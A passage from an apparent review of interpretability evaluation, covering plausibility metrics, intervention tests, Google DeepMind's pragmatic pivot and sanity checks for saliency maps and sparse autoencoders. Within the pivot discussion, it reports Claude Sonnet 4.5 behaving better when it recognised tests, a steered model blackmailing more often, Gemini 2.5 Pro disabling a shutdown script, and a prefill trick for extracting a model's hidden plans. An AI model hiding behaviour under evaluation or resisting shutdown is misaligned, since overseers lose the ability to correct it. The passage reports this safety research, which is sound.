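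In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), Jin and colleagues examine why developers of explainable AI (XAI) use plausibility, or agreement with people, as a criterion. Plausibility was the most common of twelve criteria in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 312 papers that each proposed a new explanation method. Of the 181 papers that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility.

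Jin and colleagues trace the appeal of judging explanation methods by human agreement to a habit from ordinary machine learning, where developers compare a model's answers with human answers. That makes sense for a task like recognising a bee, but the right answer for an explanation method is whatever the model did. Agreement scores depend on both the model and the method, so developers can raise them by changing either one. A model trained for agreement under a fixed method may learn better features. But if developers keep the model fixed and choose the method with the best score, they make the model's reasoning look better without changing it.

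An explanation can be understandable without being plausible, as with the source tag. One of their examples suggests that a caption can make an explanation understandable. When a classifier recognises a bee partly from the flower beneath it, a heatmap highlighting the flower is puzzling by itself, but a caption describing the highlighted part makes it clear.

### What convincing explanations do to people

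*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) measured how often people believe a model's prediction after seeing an explanation for it. It had 950 online participants, 50 in each of 19 studies, and most of them knew little about machine learning. The studies covered four methods. GradCAM draws a heatmap for an existing network. BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches of it, and its heatmap shows that evidence. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with typical patches from their training images.

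In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that participants had to use the explanation and not their own knowledge. The table gives the share of predictions that participants believed:

| Method and images | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
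| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM, everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

On average, participants found 71% of the explanations for correct predictions convincing, but also 60% of those for wrong ones. A convincing explanation therefore raised the odds that the prediction was right by a factor of only about 1.2. In a harder task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. With GradCAM on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

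The study does not establish how much of this trust the explanations caused. Kim and colleagues compared the results with chance rather than with a group that saw no explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. The study also concerns wrong predictions rather than unfaithful explanations, and BagNet's heatmap can accurately show the evidence behind a wrong prediction. But the study does undermine the idea that people can tell from an explanation's appeal whether to rely on it.

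It also compared participants' confidence with how well the heatmap located the object, as measured by the pointing game and similar scores. Both are common measures of human agreement, but for GradCAM there was almost no correlation between them. A developer who uses overlap with the object as an easy substitute for asking people may be measuring neither faithfulness nor what people find convincing.

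Experts respond to plausibility too. Jin and colleagues analysed an earlier study of theirs in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours in 25 scans, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and heatmap. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how closely each heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final answer agreed with the system's and 3.82 when it didn't. Some of this difference may arise because surgeons who already agreed with an answer rated its heatmap higher.

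If plausibility makes people accept answers without regard to whether they are correct, explanations cannot make a person and a model together better than the better of the two. Let M be the model's accuracy, H the person's, and a the chance that the person accepts the model's answer. In the simplest case the accuracy of the team is

T = aM + (1 − a)H,

which is an average of M and H and so cannot exceed the larger. With M = 90%, H = 80% and a = 70%, the team scores 87%. Jin and colleagues prove that doing better requires people to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones, by a sufficient margin. The HIVE rates of 71% and 60% would raise the team's accuracy only to about 88%, so the person would still do better to accept every answer.

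Jin and colleagues then compared 16 attribution methods on a brain-tumour classifier. Methods with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations, defined as plausible explanations of wrong predictions. This follows partly from the definition, because a method that highlights tumours more often will also do so more often when the classifier is wrong. Some of these explanations may also be faithful, since a classifier can use the tumour and still get its grade wrong. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and the five most faithful showed the same tendency but were too few for a statistical test.

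### Concepts that people do not have

A source tag is at least something for which people have a concept. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a more difficult possibility, that a language model relies on distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Let M now stand for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. Then

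H ⊆ M and X = M \ H,

where X is everything in M that is not in H. They call the members of X xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign".

Novelty alone does not put something in X. Nobody has met a mermaid, but anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what one is. A contrasting example is the halfway point between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If the activations for the two are z₁ and z₂, the midpoint ½z₁ + ½z₂ exists, but it would belong to M only if the model used that region consistently, and to X only if people had no adequate concept for what the model did there.

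Interpretability research mostly reports familiar representations, such as those of refusal, sentiment and location. Pierucci and colleagues compare the scarcity of unfamiliar findings to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of alien life in a vast universe. They argue that current methods mostly sample H. Probes and many other methods start from a property that researchers can already describe, and researchers usually judge even SAE features by whether they can name them.

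Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 1,000 distinctions in H and 1,000 in X, and that researchers find and publish 30% of those in H and 0.3% of those in X. The literature then contains 300 familiar distinctions and 3 unfamiliar ones, so about 99% of the published distinctions are familiar, even though half of the model's are not. Researchers studying a model with no distinctions in X would publish almost the same literature. Familiar published results are therefore weak evidence that X is small, but no evidence that it is large.

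A better place to look for unfamiliar distinctions is in what the named parts don't explain. The simulations that Tigges and colleagues built from descriptions of neurons failed to repair 27% of the repairable damage. Unfamiliar distinctions could account for some of that, but so could imprecise descriptions of familiar ones.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than human language can describe. Let Z be the set of a model's possible internal states at some point in its computation. Each yes-or-no distinction picks out the states that have some property, so each property corresponds to a subset of Z. If Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that it has uncountably many subsets, so no list, even an infinite one, can include them all. But an infinite list can include every finite description, ordered by length. So some properties have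 no finite description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and anyone could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it. The difficulty is how long the descriptions must be. Ten neurons that can each be only on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. At eight bits per character, there are at most 2⁴⁸⁰ descriptions of 60 characters, so almost none of the properties can have a description that short.

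This is correct, but it is equally true of ten light switches, so it doesn't show that a model has concepts beyond human understanding. Almost all of the subsets are arbitrary collections of states that no system uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most partitions of a model's states should not count as representations, and they write that whether trained models use any that fall outside human concepts is an empirical question.

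The infinite version is also weak because any distinction a network computes has a finite description, namely the weights that compute it. So no actual network could compute a property that has no finite description. X depends on whether a description is short enough, and in familiar enough terms, for a person to use. Counting subsets can't tell us that, because training favours distinctions that help predict text written by people rather than choosing among subsets at random.

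The boundary of H also depends on what people have learned. When grandmasters studied AlphaZero's puzzles, some of its chess concepts may have moved from X to H. When someone fails to name something, the fault may also be theirs, as it seems to have been with the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts.

To find members of X, Pierucci and colleagues propose to locate a structure and establish its effects before anyone tries to name it. Researchers would look for a pattern of activity that recurs across many prompts, then change it and measure some outcome Y. The pattern matters to the computation if

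P(Y | do(z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(z)),

where z is the pattern's normal value, δ is the change, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. To rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect, they would make equally large changes in random directions. They would also search for candidates on one set of data and test them on another. Only then would they ask what the pattern means, and it would become a candidate for X if its effects stayed stable while every attempt at a description failed.

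The outcome need not mean anything to people either. One of their examples is the chance that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". But someone still has to choose which outcomes to measure, and there are a huge number of possibilities. Testing 131,000 SAE features against 1,000 outcomes would take 131 million tests. With a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, about 131,000 of those tests would appear to succeed by chance, so the separate test data are essential.

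Pierucci and colleagues have not yet done such a search. They name a range of xeno-representations, all hypothetical. One, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a letter. They acknowledge that people could describe it completely, which by their own definition would place it in H.

Safety auditors test models for things they can name, such as deception, power seeking and sabotage. But a model's actions might depend on an internal variable that combines the presence of oversight, the available tools and the state of the task in a way that matches none of those categories. A method that researchers chose because it produces recognisable concepts would be poorly suited to finding that variable.

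## The case for judging methods by interventions, known answers and practical use

A third position is that agreement with people should neither validate nor discredit a method, because better standards exist. The arguments for and against human agreement both depend on knowing what the model relies on, and anyone who knows this can score a method on it directly. A method that always outlines the horse would then score lower than one that highlights what the classifier used, regardless of what people expected to see.

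Researchers can change the part of the model that a method identifies and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can also apply the method to a system whose workings they already know, or test whether people do a task better with the method than without it. The field has not settled on any of these tests, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists this lack of agreement among the main problems of interpretability.

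### Changing the part that a method names

If a circuit is what makes GPT-2 Small complete the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", then restoring the circuit's activations in a run where the model has lost that answer should bring the answer back. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the result as

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

where g could be the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Say that g is 3 on the original prompt and −1 on a corrupted one, and rises to 2 when researchers run the corrupted prompt with the circuit's original activations copied in. Recovery is then ¾. Nobody's opinion of the circuit enters this number.

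The reported score depends on the choice of prompts and changes, because it is an average over both. One of Asiaee's examples compares a network with a simplified version of it. In each trial, researchers replace some of one model's internal variables with their values on another input, make the matching replacement in the other model, and check whether the two outputs still agree. They replace each variable with probability p. With ten variables and p = 0.1, about a third of the trials replace nothing and so test only ordinary behaviour. With p = 0.5, trials replace five variables on average. A score of 95% at p = 0.1 is therefore a much weaker claim than the same score at p = 0.5.

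Intervention tests also assume that a damaged model shows how the intact one works. If other components take over the job of a removed one, an important component will look unimportant. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are hard to validate for identifiability, so a different circuit might fit the same results as one that passes. Even if the scores are accurate, a pass shows only that the explanation predicts the effects of the changes researchers tried.

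### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings were already known. They studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers, as if it were a brain. Another team had reconstructed the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections from microscope images. The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and the researchers could record or change any transistor at any moment.

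None of the analyses recovered the right answer, which is a hierarchy that electrical engineering students learn. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit work on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

One of Jonas and Kording's analyses copied studies of brain damage. They fixed each transistor in turn in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Fixing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 transistors each stopped two and 186 each stopped only one. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the 186 include Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to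 any game. The intervention was sound and its result was true, since Donkey Kong really doesn't start when certain transistors are stuck on, but this doesn't show what those transistors are for.

The other analyses produced a mixture of truths, errors and trivia:

- The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. None of the five examples had a direct role in setting it.
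- Granger causality, which asks whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where results of arithmetic go. It also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.
- A method that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six patterns found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but they say little about how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording picked the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, so human judgement had a say even here.

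Many of these results looked like published findings about brains. For example, regions of the chip had their own rhythms. Neuroscientists have suggested that such rhythms are a clue to communication between brain areas, but on the chip they were by-products. A reviewer who asked only whether the results looked familiar would probably have approved the methods.

The chip should have been easier to analyse than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, does the same thing every time and permits any experiment. The methods' failure on it is therefore more informative than success would have been, although Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from chips to brains.

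Known-answer tests assume that the built system resembles the ones researchers care about. The chip differs from those systems in a way that matters for human agreement. People designed it, so its true explanation is made of things people find natural, such as adders and registers. Researchers who plant a circuit or a hidden behaviour in a model can likewise plant only what they can think of. A method could recover every planted answer and still miss a mechanism that no designer would have thought of. Jonas and Kording also point out that knowing what to expect would have helped them, since they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

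### Google DeepMind's pivot

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team had found progress disappointing. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps, SAEs left persistent errors, and networks compensated for removed components, which made the results of interventions harder to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as behaving differently when they recognised a test.

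The team's experience with SAEs was part of the reason. For much of 2024 it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The numbers improved, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more when it began to use SAEs for tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), reports that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but that simple probes and steering vectors beat them when researchers do.

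The team now measures progress on what it calls proxy tasks, objective tasks on today's models that are meant to track a longer-term safety goal. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the activations for a prompt about being in a test and for one about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran:

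h′ = h − α(h_test − h_real)

where α sets the strength. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. One pair of prompts was enough, and nobody needed to understand the mechanism in any depth.

For the same reason, success at a task is weak evidence that an explanation is right. A footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises the possibility that the subtracted vector also contained concepts related to misalignment, and that removing it caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doesn't think this happened, but the rise to 8% doesn't rule it out.

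The team's rules limit the role of intuition. Under these rules, a change in behaviour, such as a model blackmailing more often after steering, is better evidence than an SAE feature whose top examples seem to be about tests.

In the online discussion, one critic objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team concedes in an appendix that this might be true, though its members disagree about how much weight to give it. But they expect that researchers will do too much curiosity-driven work anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

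Another commenter doubted that today's models are good stand-ins for future ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and letting the model continue. This works partly because current models don't resist it. The commenter would rather build models that do, and test methods on those. Nanda's side accepts such models for testing one narrow, specified property, but doubts that exploring them freely would teach us much about real ones. I find neither argument decisive, since every practical test today has to assume that the models tested somewhat resemble future ones.

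In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older goal of full understanding, arguing that someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao also thinks that intervention tests, including ones like Tigges and colleagues' test that replaced neurons' activity with simulations, already provide enough feedback without practical tasks. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest intervention tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and tighten them over time. A commenter replied that full understanding is out of reach because no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind.

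### When faithful explanations are useless

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness by asking 1,150 online participants to predict a classifier's answers in three scenarios. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't distinguish by shape. In the third, a classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

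Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers on seven new images without heatmaps, so that a heatmap couldn't simply give the answer away. They did this three times. For the dogs and the foxes, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals was no help. The score after K training images is

Utility-K = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

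and the overall score combines the three sessions. A control group saw heatmaps that ignored the classifier and marked whatever stood out in the picture.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
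| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. With GradCAM, participants predicted the husky classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time in the last session, compared with 62.9% without explanations, but no method helped with the foxes. The participants who saw GradCAM explanations of the husky classifier had learned a rule that no one would use to recognise a dog, so a practical test can reward a method for revealing a shortcut.

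Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with Deletion, a common faithfulness score. Deletion removes the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. Methods that did better on Deletion were no more useful, and some of the least useful methods had among the best Deletion scores.

This result is some evidence that the replacement standards disagree with one another, but it rests on only six methods, and they helped in only two scenarios. Deletion is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, because its score depends on what replaces the missing pixels, and it favours methods that use the same replacement internally. The result is therefore stronger evidence against Deletion as a guide to usefulness than against faithfulness.

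Their explanation for the foxes is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier used, but not what it detected there. Even a perfectly faithful heatmap that highlights the ears doesn't help if both species have similar ears and the classifier relies on some detail of their shape. In line with this, heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two classes.

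### Who chooses the task

A practical test leaves room for surprises because people's expectations determine only the question, not the right answer as they do in an agreement test. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion between two instructions rather than the more alarming explanation, self-preservation. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. That result fits confusion well, although a firmer order might also overcome a weak tendency to resist shutdown.

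But the choice of question still favours some methods. Most practical tasks start with a target named in advance, such as deception or awareness of being tested, and probes beat SAEs on those tasks. A benchmark with nine such tasks and one open search would rank probes first, and researchers who followed it might drop SAEs, which are better at finding things nobody has named. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) makes the related complaint that work survives if it beats simple baselines, whether or not it produces understanding.

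Measuring an explanation's usefulness to people also tests whether they can learn from it. Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues had to learn the classifier's rule from 15 images. A faithful account of a rule too complicated to learn from so few would score about 1, the same as no explanation.

The Google DeepMind team allows researchers to explore first and choose the task afterwards, which can reduce the bias. Two researchers it supervised were using SAEs to study why models make things up when they found features that seemed to activate only for people and things the model knew facts about, or only for those it didn't. They later tested these features by strengthening them, which made the model invent answers about unknown names or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Choosing a test afterwards makes it easier to pick one that the finding will pass, and the team admits that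 there are many ways to find a vector that disrupts "I don't know". It trusts this result more because the researchers found the features without reference to whether the model refused to answer.

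## Can a method please people without depending on the model?

Researchers can destroy what a network has learned and check whether a method's results still look right. This lets them estimate q, the chance that a method matches human expectations even when it doesn't track the model.

### Heatmaps from scrambled networks

Adebayo and colleagues used two such tests on heatmaps in 2018. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down until all the weights were random. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised over 95% of its training images, but it could only guess on new ones because the shuffled labels had no relation to the images. In both tests, a heatmap that shows what the original network learned should change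 a lot.

Plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards the negative values as it works backward through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a Guided Backprop map, failed in the same way. The label test visibly changed the Guided Backprop maps, but they still marked most of the handwritten digit as relevant, which a person would find plausible.

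After the researchers had scrambled several blocks of Inception v3, an image classifier, the integrated gradients heatmap still showed the recognisable outline of a bird, but the signs of the pixel scores were no longer related to the original ones. The outline survived partly because the method's formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between each pixel and the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores zero whatever the network computes. The heatmap of a white digit on a black background will therefore have the shape of the digit for any network.

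Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. The results looked strikingly similar to those of Guided Backprop. A very small network shows how this can happen. Slide a 3 × 3 filter w over the image, set negative results to zero and add up the rest to get the output l. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

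∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ, with k and l running from −1 to 1,

where a is 1 wherever the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. Inside a uniform patch the pattern of ones and zeros is the same everywhere, so all the pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge stands out, even if w is random.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

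### Objections to the tests

A heatmap can also stay the same because the image contains nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make this objection about MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Each image contains only one digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. The digit is also the correct thing to highlight for the trained network, so a method could produce the same map for both networks and describe both faithfully.

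They describe the problem as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Let S(x; Mₜ) be the heatmap of image x for a network trained on task t, and S(x; M′) the heatmap for a random network. The effect of training on the heatmap is then

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Adebayo and colleagues included only ordinary tasks in this sum. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which the correct heatmap should look different from that of a random network. For example, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backprop highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend on only one of them. Guided Backprop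 highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but highlighted both for a random network.

The claim that Guided Backprop's maps are independent of the model was therefore too strong, but the original finding still holds for photographs of a single, centred object. People often judge heatmaps on such photographs, and a viewer who sees a crisp outline of a bird cannot tell from it whether the network has been trained. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since plain gradients and Guided Backprop both pass their version of it.

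Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when the network is scrambled. Random noise ranks very high, because one noise map never resembles the next. Scrambling a network from the output downward leaves the activations in the lower layers unchanged. Units that were strongly active there will probably still contribute strongly to the scrambled output, so even a faithful heatmap should change only in part. A heatmap that doesn't change at all is still suspect, but a large change is poor evidence of quality.

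### Readable features in random networks

For language models, the same question arises about automated interpretability scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) scored 200 randomly chosen features of each SAE using a method called detection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each feature from up to 15 passages, in a phrase such as "math expressions". A separate copy then used the description to judge which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing gives a score of 0.5.

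A feature can score well on this test whether or not the model learned or uses it. It only has to be active on texts that a short phrase can pick out.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether random networks also contain such features. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version used the model's weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and scored them, mostly by fuzzing, the version with marked tokens.

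In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

The control suggests an explanation. A random network has learned nothing about words, but it starts from the same numbers whenever it meets the same word. An SAE can therefore find a feature for that word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few such features, x = Dz, where D holds their directions and almost all the entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

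Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new, but z is the same, so the same features are active on the same texts. Real networks are not linear, and in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can also make activations sparser than their inputs. They leave open which effect matters more.

A different measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each feature, let pₜ be the share of its activity that falls on token t in its top examples. The entropy

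H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

is zero if the feature is active on only one token, and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer. In the random ones it stayed low. Some features of the trained models combined high entropy with a high interpretability score, which means that they were active on many different words with something in common. The average score hid this difference, because a feature for "trainers" counts for as much as a feature for an abstract idea.

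The scorer was right about "trainers", since the feature is active on that word. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE may accurately describe the little that a random network does. But readable features alone don't show that a model has learned something. The score does separate trained from random models in some settings. The gap between the two was wider in small Pythia models, and earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear difference.

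### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features each on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and compared them with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In the second, the encoder was random and fixed. In the third, the "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions started out random and could turn by at most 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points).

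If the usual scores detect meaningful features, the handicapped versions should do much worse. On the automated interpretability score they reached 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Two other tests measured what the features could be used for. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and records how accurately it does so alone. Causal editing copies some of the feature values for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still writes that people there speak French. These are the averages over three runs for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK, together with the share of the variation in the activations that each version reproduced:

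| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline scores for handicapped SAEs, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing against the trained SAE's 0.72 on both, thus come from different versions, and none of them matches the trained SAE on everything. The editing score averages two parts, one for changing the right attribute and one for leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The random decoder scored barely higher. Across several layers, types of SAE and a second model, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

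The interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and two of the three handicapped versions had a fully trained encoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The score is therefore sensitive to a random encoder, but it doesn't measure whether the direction attached to a feature means anything. That matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour by strengthening the feature.

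The soft-frozen version's success at editing is harder to explain. When the researchers raised the cosine limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the share of a direction's squared length that was free to change fell from 36% to about 10%, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. So a likelier explanation than the directions' freedom to learn is that the editing procedure learns which feature values to copy. With tens of thousands to choose from, it may find a combination that works even if no single direction is meaningful.

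Like human readability, the editing score is therefore a weak measure. It is an intervention test of the kind the third position recommends, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a feature, but a nearly random set of directions got full marks on it too.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added together about 20 of them at a time, some far more often than others. All four types of SAE that they trained on these sums explained about 71% of the variance:

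explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction / variance of the activations)

Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a bad sign for anyone hoping to find a rare, unexpected mechanism with an SAE, because an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still miss the rare features. However, the artificial features were independent, unlike those in a real network. TopK also did not keep its advantage on Gemma, where its handicapped versions again came close to the trained one.

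### Faults in the scoring

Some test sets make it possible to score well without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features and their scores. The examples that activate a feature are usually 17 tokens long, cut so that the activity peaks at the ninth token. In the examples that don't activate it, the marks are almost always elsewhere. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked, and measured its balanced accuracy:

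½ × (share correct on activating examples + share correct on the others)

For 500 features of GPT-2 Small, the rule scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the site's code. If the marks in the non-activating examples are placed at random instead, the rule's score drops to 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks does not depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969.

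The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut. It gave the wrong answer in only 16 examples for each scorer, and the models rarely used it there. But a scorer trained on this kind of data might well learn it. Chen trained a small scorer without any descriptions, and it still reached 83% of the score of the same design trained with descriptions.

Shuffling the descriptions tests whether a scorer needs them. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it read the right description, and 0.013 when it read another feature's. The descriptions therefore carry information about when features are active, and the high scores are not just an artefact of the test. This check can't show whether the features come from a trained network, because a correct description of the "trainers" feature would pass it too.

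Scores for individual features are also unstable, as van der Ben and colleagues found when they varied the choice of example texts. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

which is close to 1 if each feature keeps roughly the same score under different conditions. When they merely reworded the descriptions, the ICC of simulation scores was 0.86 on one model and 0.93 on the other. For fuzzing it was 0.24 and 0.27, so a feature's fuzzing score depends heavily on the wording. Detection was the most stable score overall.

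Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but this instability doesn't invalidate their result, because averages over many features are much more stable than the scores of single features. They also got similar results with detection.

The noise does matter for small differences like those between the trained and handicapped SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, partly by running each test five times on the same SAE. Scores from two single runs have to differ by about 0.016 on automated interpretability, or 0.035 on single-feature probing, before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' gaps were 0.03 on both. By this standard, the interpretability gap is probably real but small, and a probing gap of that size could be noise.

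Chanin found worse problems in two tests that work by switching features off. One of them, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a probe that has learned a false association, for instance because all the doctors in its training data were men. It then removes the SAE features most closely tied to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as an SAE trained, as if training made it worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial activations, using the true features, and Spurious Correlation Removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

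The most reliable test in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. Even this test could not reliably distinguish small variations on the same type of SAE. Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing against known answers, because the first requires real text and the second requires a real language model.

### Scores based on human labels

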